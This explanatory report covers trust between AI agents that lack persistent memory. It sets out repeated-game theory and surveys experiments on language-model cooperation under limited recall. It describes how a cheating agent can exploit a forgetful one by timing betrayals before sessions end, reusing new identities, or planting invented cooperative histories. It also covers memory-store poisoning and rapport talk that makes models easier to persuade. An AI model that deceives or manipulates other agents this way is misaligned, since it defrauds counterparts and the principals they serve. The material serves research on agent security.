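# Trust between AI agents that cannot remember each other

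## Why trust starts again from nothing when an agent keeps no memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task for someone by reading messages, operating other software and choosing its next step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who is responsible for what it does. Agents now deal with one another as well as with people, for example when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. In most such dealings, one side has to go first by paying, handing over data or starting work, and then depends on the other to do its part. Trust here means the willingness to go first.

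People and firms decide whom to trust based largely on past conduct. Under direct reciprocity, they treat a counterpart according to how it treated them. Under indirect reciprocity, they treat it according to how it treated others, which requires a reputation, meaning a record or summary of its past conduct. Both kinds of reciprocity require someone to remember or record that conduct and link it to the party now asking for trust. An agent that carries nothing from one conversation into the next can do neither on its own, so a counterpart that cheated it yesterday can win its trust today on the same terms as before. This return of trust to its starting level is called a fresh start.

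Any remedy involves a record, which is worth keeping only if it changes how someone behaves. Records differ in what they contain, who can read them and whom they describe.

### What an agent can see

A session is one continuous conversation or task, within which an agent can see what both sides have said so far. The model itself retains nothing between replies, although the agent appears to remember the earlier part of the session. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". The developer's program therefore sends the earlier messages again with each new one, and the model rereads them all. OpenAI also lets a program point to the previous response, or use a stored conversation object that it can resume weeks later on another device. These options spare the developer the resending, but the model still works from old text that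 the system supplies again, and a developer who chains responses pays for the earlier text at every turn.

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request, limits how much of the past an agent can recover in this way. A conversation also does not ordinarily change the model itself, since OpenAI does not train on data sent through its developer interface without the customer's explicit consent.

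An agent keeps information from one session to the next only if software saves it before the session ends and loads it when the next one begins. Information kept this way is persistent memory. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) similarly distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the state of an ongoing session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. A memoryless agent has only short-term memory. It can notice that a counterpart has cheated it and act on that until the session ends.

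### How common persistent memory is, and why operators leave it off

By late 2026 persistent memory is easy to get, but developers still usually have to add it. Consumer products are further along. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, as well as the facts the user had asked it to save (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). Users can switch this off.

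An agent that a developer builds usually starts without memory. Managed Agents is the service on which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs agents for its customers. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every session there "starts with a fresh context by default", and whatever state the agent built up disappears when the session ends. Developers who want continuity must create a memory store, a collection of text documents, and attach it when the session opens, because they cannot attach one later. The feature is still in beta. Developers who run agents on their own systems have a separate memory tool, which Anthropic's *Memory tool* lists as available on all Claude 4 and later models. They must add it to each request and supply the storage themselves. Strands, a framework for building agents, has the same default. Without its memory component, an agent "starts every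 conversation from zero", according to Strands Agents' *Memory*.

It is harder to say how many deployed agents run with memory on. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* surveys about a dozen working products, including Claude Code, LangGraph, Mem0 and LangMem. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* names four customers, including Netflix and Rakuten, and credits memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors at Rakuten. This vendor announcement is decent evidence that companies use the feature, but poor evidence of what share of agents do.

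An agent with memory switched on may still not remember how its counterparts behaved. Anthropic's examples of what to store are user preferences, project conventions, past mistakes and domain knowledge, and it suggests one store for each end user, team or project. Neither list includes the other party to a deal, though a developer who thought of it could keep a store for each counterpart. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not retain every detail and that it decides which information is relevant to a response. An agent could recall that its user prefers invoices in euros but have no record of the supplier that took the money last month.

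Operators have respectable reasons to leave persistent memory off:

- **Regulation.** Anthropic does not offer Managed Agents, with or without memory, for work under HIPAA, the US law on health data. It offers zero data retention there only to customers who host the agents themselves. OpenAI disables its improved memory by default in its healthcare and regulated workspaces, and tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it.
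- **Security.** Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, in its June 2026 edition, warned that hostile text in a web page or a user's message could induce an agent to write malicious content into its store, which later sessions would then read as trusted memory.
- **Stale facts.** AAIF cites a test, STALE, of whether models notice that later evidence has overtaken something they stored. The best model got 55.2% right.
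- **Deletion.** Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and AAIF makes the same point about summaries and profiles in general. An operator who owes customers a right to erasure may find it simpler never to store anything.

A user can also opt out for a single conversation. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a mode that stays out of the chat history, and in which the user can turn personalisation off before the first message. Even when developers choose to keep memory, Anthropic recommends that they periodically delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time. This is sensible, but it also means that any counterpart that stays away long enough gets a fresh start.

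### Why a threat of retaliation needs recall

Game theory's standard account of how self-interested parties come to cooperate assumes that they have recall. It usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate, used a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore yields one unit more whatever the other player does. Two rational players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

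Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, that the same two players meet for another. Suppose also that both follow the rule known as grim trigger: cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect for ever. A player who sticks to the rule expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

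A player who defects now gains 3 at once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Dividing the one-off gain from cheating by the gap between the best payoff and the punishment payoff gives the same threshold, (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Players face the same future in every round, so a player with no reason to defect today has no reason to defect tomorrow. The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best reply to a player who has started to defect for good.

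This result requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, then in the one before, and so on back to the start. Even without that knowledge, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, universal defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Under grim trigger, a player cooperates as long as the record shows no defection. If one player cannot remember past rounds, its record is always empty, so it keeps cooperating even after being cheated. An opponent that knows this can earn 3 a round by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating, and the total gain grows with the number of rounds. With δ at 0.99, the expected number of rounds is 100, so the opponent can expect 300 units from constant defection and 200 from constant cooperation. The forgetful player can protect itself only by defecting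 from the start, which leaves both players with 1 a round. Because a player's memory deters its opponent from cheating, an agent that adds memory to itself mainly changes the incentives of others.

Agents need surprisingly little memory to sustain cooperation, and the important difference is between seeing one past round and seeing none. Tewolde and colleagues also consider players who see only the last few rounds and cooperate if every round they see was mutual cooperation. In the two-player game, one visible round is enough. After one defection, both players defect in the next round. The record of that round then shows defection, so the punishment continues indefinitely.

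Language models broadly behave as this account predicts. Tewolde and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play against each other and told them to maximise their own points. In single games, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly always. When the same two models played repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time and the last three rounds visible, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 1.10 to 1.77, where 2 is full cooperation. Each pairing was run only three times, so it seems right that the paper bases its claims on the aggregates. The repeated games also added both a future and a visible past, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recall without experiments that vary recall alone.

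### The trust game

The prisoner's dilemma is symmetrical, and trust usually isn't: one side takes the risk and the other has the opportunity to abuse it. The trust game captures this. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, an investor has already placed $1 with a counterpart and must decide whether to place another $4. The counterpart's business multiplies whatever it holds by four. Without seeing whether the extra $4 has arrived, the counterpart decides whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them. With the investor's payoff first, the outcomes are these:

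| | Counterpart shares | Counterpart keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | (10, 10) | (0, 20) |
| **Investor does not invest** | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |

In the bottom row, the investor holds back and still has the $4, while the counterpart has the original dollar, which has grown to $4. If the counterpart shares that $4, the investor ends with $6 and the counterpart with $2. Otherwise, each ends with $4.

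In a single game, the counterpart does better by keeping, whether the investor invests (20 against 10) or holds back (4 against 2). An investor who expects this holds back, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 10. But an investor may reasonably think that some counterparts are honest, because their principals instructed them to be or because they have other business to protect. Let p be the probability the investor gives to this counterpart sharing. Investing then yields 10p on average, and holding back yields 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. Investing is at least as good when 10p ≥ 4 + 2p, or p ≥ 1/2, so a one-off investor should invest if it thinks the counterpart is at least as likely to share as to keep.

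During a session, the investor can revise its estimate p as it watches its counterpart. An investor without memory loses that revision when the session ends and starts the next one with its initial p, whatever that was. This happens whether the counterpart was honest or dishonest.

Honest counterparts earn less because of this lack of memory when the investor's initial estimate is low. For example, an investor might start at p = 0.4 and raise its estimate above one half after seeing the counterpart share once. In each new session it holds back for one round, sees the counterpart share the return on the original dollar, and invests from then on. In a five-round session the honest counterpart earns 42, instead of the 50 it would have earned with an investor that knew it. Over a hundred sessions it earns 4,200. If the investor remembered it, the investor would hold back only in the first session,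 and the total would be 4,992.

### A hundred sessions with a cheat

The damage is greater when the initial estimate is generous. For example, an investor and a counterpart might meet for 100 sessions of five rounds each. The investor starts each session willing to invest. It remembers what happens within the session, so once the counterpart keeps the money, the investor stops investing until the session ends. Only the counterpart knows which round is the last.

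An honest counterpart earns 10 in each round and 50 in the session. One that keeps the money in the first round gets 20, then is refused in the remaining four rounds and gets 4 in each, for a total of 36. Memory within the session therefore deters immediate cheating. But a counterpart that cheats earns more the longer it waits. It gets 42 if it first keeps the money in round two, 48 in round three, 54 in round four and 60 in round five, so cheating beats honesty from the fourth round onward. The best plan is to share in the first four rounds and keep the money in the fifth, after which the session ends and the evidence is lost.

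All of the cheat's advantage comes from knowing when the session will end. Suppose each round leads to another with probability 0.8, so that sessions still last five rounds on average but nobody knows which round will be the last. From any round onward, honesty then yields an expected 50, while keeping yields 20 plus an expected four rounds at 4, or 36. Grim trigger holds in this game whenever the continuation probability is at least (20 − 10)/(20 − 4) = 5/8, and 0.8 is above that. An operator who cannot give an agent persistent memory could get some of the benefit by keeping counterparts uncertain about when a session will end. Many tasks do not allow this because everyone can tell when the end is near, as in a purchase, which ends when the goods arrive.

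Back in the version where the counterpart knows the end, the totals over 100 sessions depend on what the investor carries across:

| Investor | Counterpart | Counterpart earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets between sessions | Shares four times, then keeps | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Remembers and never invests again | Shares four times, then keeps | 2,040 | 2,020 |
| Remembers and refuses for one session after each betrayal | Shares four times, then keeps | 4,000 | 3,000 |
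| Any of the three | Always honest | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the second row, the cheat gets 60 in the first session and then 20 in each of the other 99, because both sides get 4 a round when nobody invests. Cheating earns it far less than honesty would if the investor remembers, but 1,000 more if the investor forgets.

In the last column, the forgetful investor earns 4,000 against this cheat, while the unforgiving one earns 2,020. Forgetting pays more here because a session with the cheat is still better than refusing to deal. The investor earns 40 from the four shared rounds and nothing from the fifth, compared with 20 for refusing. Anyone who measured the value of memory by having agents with and without it play against a fixed population of cheats would conclude that memory does harm.

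Memory helps the investor by changing the counterpart's plan before the first session. If the counterpart knows that the investor remembers, it compares the 2,040 it would earn by cheating with the 5,000 it would earn by staying honest, and it stays honest. The investor then earns 5,000 as well, compared with 4,000 for a forgetful investor. This gain depends on the counterpart responding to the threat. A counterpart that doesn't know about the investor's memory, or that runs on a fixed script, will cheat anyway, and carrying out the threat then costs the investor almost half its income. By the same logic, counterparts would treat a forgetful investor honestly for as long as they believed it had a memory. An operator who installs persistent memory for protection therefore has some reason to advertise it.

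A threat milder than permanent refusal can work. One betrayal gains the cheat an extra 10, and it loses 6 in each round the investor refuses. Refusing the first two rounds of the next session is therefore enough to make cheating unprofitable, and refusing the whole session is more than enough. Milder retaliation also limits the loss when the threat fails, as the third row of the table shows. But it requires a more detailed record, which must include when the betrayal happened and whether the investor has already retaliated.

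Even when the investor remembers past sessions, a counterpart that knows session 100 is the last can still gain by being honest until the final round and then keeping the money. This earns it 5,010 in total, 10 more than complete honesty would. With the forgetful investor, the gain from cheating was 1,000.

### Three different failures

Every problem so far has arisen because the investor forgets the event. The simplest case is erasure between sessions, but there are subtler ones. Systems that run long sessions often replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction, and AAIF warns that a detail the summary omits may no longer be readily available to the model. An early betrayal can be lost this way in the middle of a session. The agent can also fail to save it, or save it and not look it up later. Better storage and retrieval can fix all of these problems, and products that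 provide them exist. For instance, when a developer adds Anthropic's memory tool, the system automatically instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else.

Remembering past sessions does not help an investor that cannot recognise its counterpart. Suppose the investor keeps a perfect record, but the same cheat uses a new name in each of the 100 sessions, a practice known as whitewashing. The record then shows 100 apparent strangers who each cheated once. If the investor keeps treating strangers as it did at first, the payoffs are again 6,000 and 4,000, the same as with no record. It could learn from the record to distrust strangers in general, but then it would turn away honest newcomers too, and lose 30 for every five-round session it might have had with one of them. The investor needs each counterpart to have an identity that is hard to replace.

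The investor may also remember the event and recognise the name but still be wrong, because the agent behind the name has changed. An agent's conduct depends on its model, its instructions and the principal who gave them, and any of these can change while the name stays the same. The model is the easiest to change, because it is a single field in the requests that OpenAI documents, and an operator can replace it by editing one line. An investor may have a record of 250 good rounds with a counterpart over 50 sessions, but the counterpart's owner may have replaced that system last night. A bad record can also be out of date. If an honest principal takes over the agent, an unforgiving investor gives up 30 a session to punish the previous principal, who is no longer involved. To guard against these errors, an investor needs to know which model, instructions and principal were behind the name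 at the time of each entry. Its own notes will seldom include this, because it sees only what the counterpart chooses to show.

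## Language models playing repeated games with their recall cut short

In theory, agents that can see one past round can cooperate much more easily than agents that can see none, and seeing more rounds adds little. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* by keeping the stated chance of another round fixed and varying only how many past rounds the models could see. Seeing the first few rounds helped about as much as theory predicts, but longer recall often made cooperation worse.

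### How the experiment worked

The team used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Llama-3.3-70B. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. Each copy could see the moves and payoffs of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the team ran every combination three times.

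Each agent's prompt included instructions to maximise its total long-run payoff, reason briefly in writing before each move, and expect another round with 99% probability. Cooperation becomes possible at much lower continuation probabilities, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5/8 in the trust game. The games probably did not actually use the 99% figure, since the paper describes them as 500 rounds long, and a game with a 1% chance of stopping after each round would reach round 500 less than once in a hundred tries.

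Agents with zero recall apparently got the same prompt, including the statement that the other player would see their move in future rounds. This was false, since the other player was a copy that also had no recall. But these agents still had a stated reason to care about the future, so their lack of recall is the most likely explanation for how they played.

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game had the payoffs set out earlier, with those of the prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 100. In the trust game, the cooperation rate counts investing and sharing together. There were two other games:

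- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so each point contributed returns half a point to everyone, including the contributor.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant also pays 2 points to the lower one. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

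### What the first remembered rounds changed

With no recall, the models cooperated in 0.2% to 14.5% of trust-game moves. The range in the prisoner's dilemma was much wider, from 2.7% for Gemma to 81.7% for Mistral. One remembered round took all seven models to at least 99% in the prisoner's dilemma. The effect in the trust game was less uniform, as the percentages of cooperative moves show:

| Model | No rounds visible | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
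|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.6 | 38.7 | 45.0 | 21.3 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four games, models cooperated more when they could see one previous round than when they could see none in 24 cases, and more when they could see two than none in all 28. This strongly supports the theory's main claim about recall, because what the models were told about future rounds never changed.

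The low cooperation rates at zero recall depend partly on the models writing out their reasoning. When they gave only a move, zero-recall cooperation was between 87% and 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, but still below 10% in the trust game. So an agent without memory isn't always suspicious. Some of these models cooperated regardless of who the other player was, which works well against a copy of themselves but would make them easy for other agents to exploit.

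### Why longer recall often made things worse

Beyond the first few visible rounds, the trend reversed. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds visible and 20.6% with 80. Between those two lengths, cooperation fell by at least three percentage points in 18 of the 28 settings, and by more than ten points in 16 of those. In the other ten settings, it stayed above 90% at every recall length from two rounds up. With less cooperation, Gemma's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 to 5.19 a round, where mutual cooperation yields 10 and mutual defection yields 4.

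The "curse" in the title is mostly a drop in cooperation relative to short recall. Agents with 80 visible rounds cooperated more than agents with no recall in 23 of the 28 settings, including all seven in the trust game, although the gain in that game was under four points for three of the models.

Liu and colleagues explain the decline by how long a defection stays in view. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so even a cooperative agent will occasionally defect. Its partner retaliates, and both moves go into the record. An agent that sees only the last two rounds stops seeing these moves after two cooperative rounds, but an agent that sees the last 80 keeps seeing them for 80 rounds. In the theory of grim trigger, players never have to carry out the threat of permanent punishment. If they sometimes defect by accident, they do have to carry it out, which lowers their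 payoffs. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues that found very long memory also reduced cooperation among people.

Long histories might reduce cooperation simply because models handle long prompts badly. To check, the team kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. With only two real rounds left, cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma and from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36.3%, and Mistral rose from 34.8% to 45.4%. The prompts were as long as before, so the content of the histories must explain most of the decline in cooperation. With 40 real rounds left, cooperation was back below 12% for Gemma and Llama-4-Scout.

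The models also readily accepted a false record in this test. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 50.8% of the time when it saw only two rounds, but 97.4% when 78 invented good rounds came before them. The agents could not check the record, so a counterpart that could write to it would gain a lot of unearned trust.

Asking models for a move without written reasoning often prevented the decline in cooperation. At 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every trust-game move without reasoning and in 6.9% with it. The paper's headline comparisons use the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation most, so they overstate the typical effect. Across all 28 settings at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, equal in seven and lower in four. In the public goods game, Gemma cooperated in 53% of moves with reasoning and in none without it. Reasoning seems to make old defections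 matter more, but removing it does not reliably prevent the decline.

**Forward-looking reasoning.** In about 378,000 samples of the models' reasoning, words about risk and betrayal were about as frequent with 80 rounds visible as with two, while words about cooperation became rarer, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. These counts are weak evidence of a cause, because a model whose partner keeps defecting has less cooperation to write about.

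A more direct test used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. The team trained Mistral on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen for their focus on the future. With 80 rounds visible, Mistral's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

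Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to look ahead. But they found that 98% of the reasoning selected this way ended in cooperation, so Mistral may just have learned to cooperate. They acknowledge that their design reduces but doesn't eliminate this possibility, and they point to the transfer between games as evidence against it. The game rules in the paper's appendix weaken that reply, because the cooperative move has the same label, A0, in three of the four games. Only the traveler's dilemma really tests transfer. The result in that game was impressive at 80 rounds, but at some other lengths 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into defection. The team also didn't test the retrained model against a cheat, and a player that always cooperates would presumably lose badly to one.

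### Erasing the history in the middle of a game

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing a bad history did not restore cooperation. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 48 simulations, in which each agent played 20 rounds against a script that always defects. At round 14, they removed the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three rounds, or cut it to the last seven. A control group kept its record, and some agents never saw any history. In half of the simulations, the researchers also asked the agents to write reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt for later rounds.

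Average cooperation fell from 25.6% before round 14 to 20.1% afterwards. The paper's results don't support its conclusion that erasing the evidence of defection deepens the collapse of cooperation. Cooperation fell by 5.4 percentage points in the control group and by 5.1 in the group that lost the record of defections. Removing defections from the record could not have affected the agents that never saw any history, yet their cooperation fell by 6.0 points under that treatment and by 0.7 in the control. Differences of about five points can therefore arise from noise in this experiment.

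The experiment's design also made a return to cooperation unlikely. The opponent defected in every round, so an agent that saw only the last three or seven rounds still saw nothing but defection. Because the opponent kept defecting after the wipe, cooperating again would have been a mistake. The wipe left the agents' written reflections intact, so an agent may have lost the record of 14 defections but kept its own advice to protect itself by defecting. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 among those that did not.

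In the first 14 rounds, agents that saw their history cooperated 16.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for agents that never saw it. Those with the history started out cooperating, but almost all stopped after the first betrayal. Those without it hardly reduced their cooperation over the whole game. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 points, a lone cooperator gets 0, and mutual defection gives each player 1. The script therefore scored about 2.4 points a round against agents without the history and about 1.7 against those with it. This is a small but direct measurement of what a player can gain from an opponent that keeps forgetting it.

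In both experiments, a visible record of defection suppressed cooperation, and the results suggest that models' written reasoning can make the effect worse. The experiments changed the record in different ways, so their differing results on whether this helps may not conflict. Liu and colleagues replaced bad rounds with good ones, did not show agents their earlier reasoning, and paired them with copies that could return to cooperation. Monoli and colleagues removed evidence without replacing it, left the reflections in place, and used an opponent that never changed. An agent whose session ends without saved notes loses both the record and its conclusions about it, so its next session should resemble the condition with no history more than the mid-game wipe.

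### Pairs with unequal recall

Agents that meet in practice will often remember different amounts. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80, again using copies of one model. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory agent cooperated 32.3% of the time and the long-memory agent 4.2%. With Mistral, the rates were 40.7% and 30.5%. The trust game gives its players different roles, and the short-memory agent was always player 1, so the roles may explain some of the gap.

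For most models, pairs with one long-memory and one short-memory agent cooperated more than pairs with two long-memory agents and less than pairs with two short-memory agents. The paper describes the effect as contagious, with one long-memory agent making its forgiving partners cooperate less, but the evidence from the three-player game is mixed. Groups of Llama-4-Scout with two long-memory members cooperated 90.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for groups of only short-memory agents. GPT-OSS-20B fits the description better, since a lone short-memory agent cooperated in 37.7% of its moves while its two partners cooperated in 5.0% of theirs.

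### Why remembering one round can be enough

In the trust-game pairs, the agent that remembered more also gave less. Its longer memory was not necessarily an advantage in itself. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that when the same game is repeated indefinitely against an opponent with a fixed short-memory strategy, a player with a longer memory can score just as well using some strategy that remembers no more than the opponent's does.

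Their argument concerns a forgetful player X, who remembers only the recent history H₀, and an opponent Y, who also remembers some older history H₁. X's move can depend only on H₀. For any given H₀, then, nothing that Y does with H₁ can change what X does in that round. The players' average scores depend only on how often each combination of moves occurs. All that matters about Y's strategy is therefore how likely he is to make each move y after each recent history, averaged over the older histories that come with it:

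P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) × P(H₁ | H₀), summed over all H₁.

A player who remembered only H₀ could use these averaged probabilities directly without changing either player's score. Suppose X remembers one round and Y has an elaborate rule based on the last 1,000. If the rule leads Y to cooperate after 70% of the rounds in which both cooperated, he could instead cooperate at random with 70% probability after such rounds, and the scores would be the same. The same goes for the other three possible outcomes of the previous round. As *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) restates the result, a player who remembers one round can treat a long-memory opponent as if that opponent also remembered only one.

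The proof assumes that the same two players repeat a game indefinitely, with fixed moves and payoffs, and that they care about long-run average scores. The averaged strategy also depends on how X plays, because X's play affects which older histories occur. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that Y cannot know before the game begins which outcomes to average over. So he cannot discard his memory and play the shorter strategy from the start.

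The result also applies to only one pair of players at a time. A player who meets many different opponents can use a long memory to work out which kind it is facing, and there may be no single short-memory strategy that matches its play against all of them. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolving populations drawn from 164 strategies. Players with long memories outperformed many of the strategies that do well between two players. An agent in a busy market is closer to a player with many opponents than to one in an endless game with a single partner.

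Within a pair, though, one remembered round gives a player a surprising amount of control. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, Press and Dyson show that X can fix Y's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever Y does. To hold it at 2, for example, X could cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that X cooperates |
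|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3/4 |
| X cooperated and Y defected | 1/4 |
| X defected and Y cooperated | 1/2 |
| Both defected | 1/4 |

If Y always defects, X cooperates a quarter of the time, and Y averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates two thirds of the time in the long run, and Y averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. Y gains nothing by defecting because X then cooperates less often.

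A player with zero recall can't do this, since it cannot tell the four rows apart and has to cooperate with the same probability p in all of them. Y then averages 3p if he always cooperates and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p if he always defects. Defecting scores more whatever p is, so X's only protection is to defect every time. The theorem still holds, because Y's longer memory adds nothing to his score when X treats him the same however he behaves.

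The theorem assumes a game that continues indefinitely, so it also does not cover an agent that remembers the current session but not earlier ones. Such an agent can respond to the previous round much as X does, but it cannot respond to a betrayal in the final round of a session.

### Larger models and more capable opponents

The experiments with reduced recall leave out much of what matters for agents in use. Most of the models were small. The seven in *The Memory Curse* have between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, going by their names, and the mid-game test mainly used OpenAI's and Google's cheaper models. Each setting in *The Memory Curse* was run three times, and some results varied widely between runs. For example, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% in the traveler's dilemma at 40 rounds, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points.

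The narrow choice of opponents is a more serious weakness. An agent playing a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same habits, including the same readiness to forgive, and the script that always defects is too crude to win any trust. Neither experiment included an opponent that timed its defection for just before the record disappeared, or matched an agent with no recall against one that remembered and could adapt.

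Stronger models have been tested too, but most of the tests with published designs address other questions. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 with older models over 20 rounds, with each model given the outcome of one round before it plays the next. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) runs GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models for 10 rounds against copies of themselves and against four fixed policies, none of which adapts to what the model remembers. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write a complete strategy that then runs as a program, so the model's own recall does not affect play. Games of 10 or 20 rounds are also too short to show whether an 80-round memory harms these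 models as it harmed the smaller ones.

In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played against each other and against fixed strategies, with the full history visible. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which kept cooperating even after a betrayal. Models given the same prompt differed so much that it is risky to assume recall affects them all in the same way.

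Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated through round nine and defected in round ten, the known final round. This behavior matters more for forgetful agents, because the cheat in the hundred-session example used the same plan to profit from a forgetful investor.

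## Winning trust in one conversation, abusing it, and starting again

In the repeated games, a counterpart could earn trust only through its moves. In a conversation it can also earn trust by talking, which requires it to give up much less. The cheat in the hundred-session example shared the proceeds in four rounds before each betrayal. If a few friendly messages can earn some of the same trust, a cheat whose past the agent has forgotten can betray it again almost at once.

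### How small talk makes a model easier to persuade

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such talk in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in single sessions without persistent memory. In each session, one copy of a model, the trustee, tried to win the trust of another copy of the same model, the trustor. The team collected all the replies in July 2025, so the models are now several generations old.

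The team built trust in three ways:

- **Small talk.** The trustee opened an informal conversation, and each side sent three messages. Eight versions of the trustee's instructions asked for different approaches, such as humour, empathy or offers of help.
- **A script.** The team wrote six short conversations in advance and showed them to the trustor as if they had just taken place. In some of them the two sides already knew each other, for example as creative collaborators.
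- **A claimed relationship.** The trustor's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, described an existing bond with the trustee, such as a long collaboration. The team tried these instructions both with and without small talk.

None of this gave the trustor any evidence that the trustee had ever helped it or kept a promise.

To measure persuasion, the team first asked the trustor a question with no prior conversation and recorded its answer. After the trust-building, the trustee sent one message arguing for a different answer. The trustor replied and then answered the question again, and the team counted a changed answer as a success. For each question and model, the argument was identical in every condition, so any difference in success had to come from what preceded the argument. The team used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 questions about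 which of two politicians had done more good.

The models were easy to persuade even without trust-building. Depending on the model, the argument alone changed 36% to 78% of answers to the contentious questions and 23% to 61% of answers about politicians. The next table shows how many percentage points each kind of trust-building added, averaged over the three models. The ranges cover the different versions of each kind.

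| What the trustor saw before the argument | Contentious questions | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 15.5 to 18.1 | 5.4 to 9.9 |
| A prewritten script | 9.3 to 16.1 | −0.2 to 8.7 |
| An instruction saying only that the other party is an AI | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| An instruction describing a trusting relationship | 10.3 to 20.0 | 5.2 to 17.1 |
| The same instruction, followed by small talk | 17.9 to 25.4 | 9.3 to 16.4 |

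Even when the trustee had no instructions on how to build rapport, small talk added 17.4 points on the contentious questions, about the same as the average of 17.1 for all eight versions. A cheat would therefore not need a carefully designed opening.

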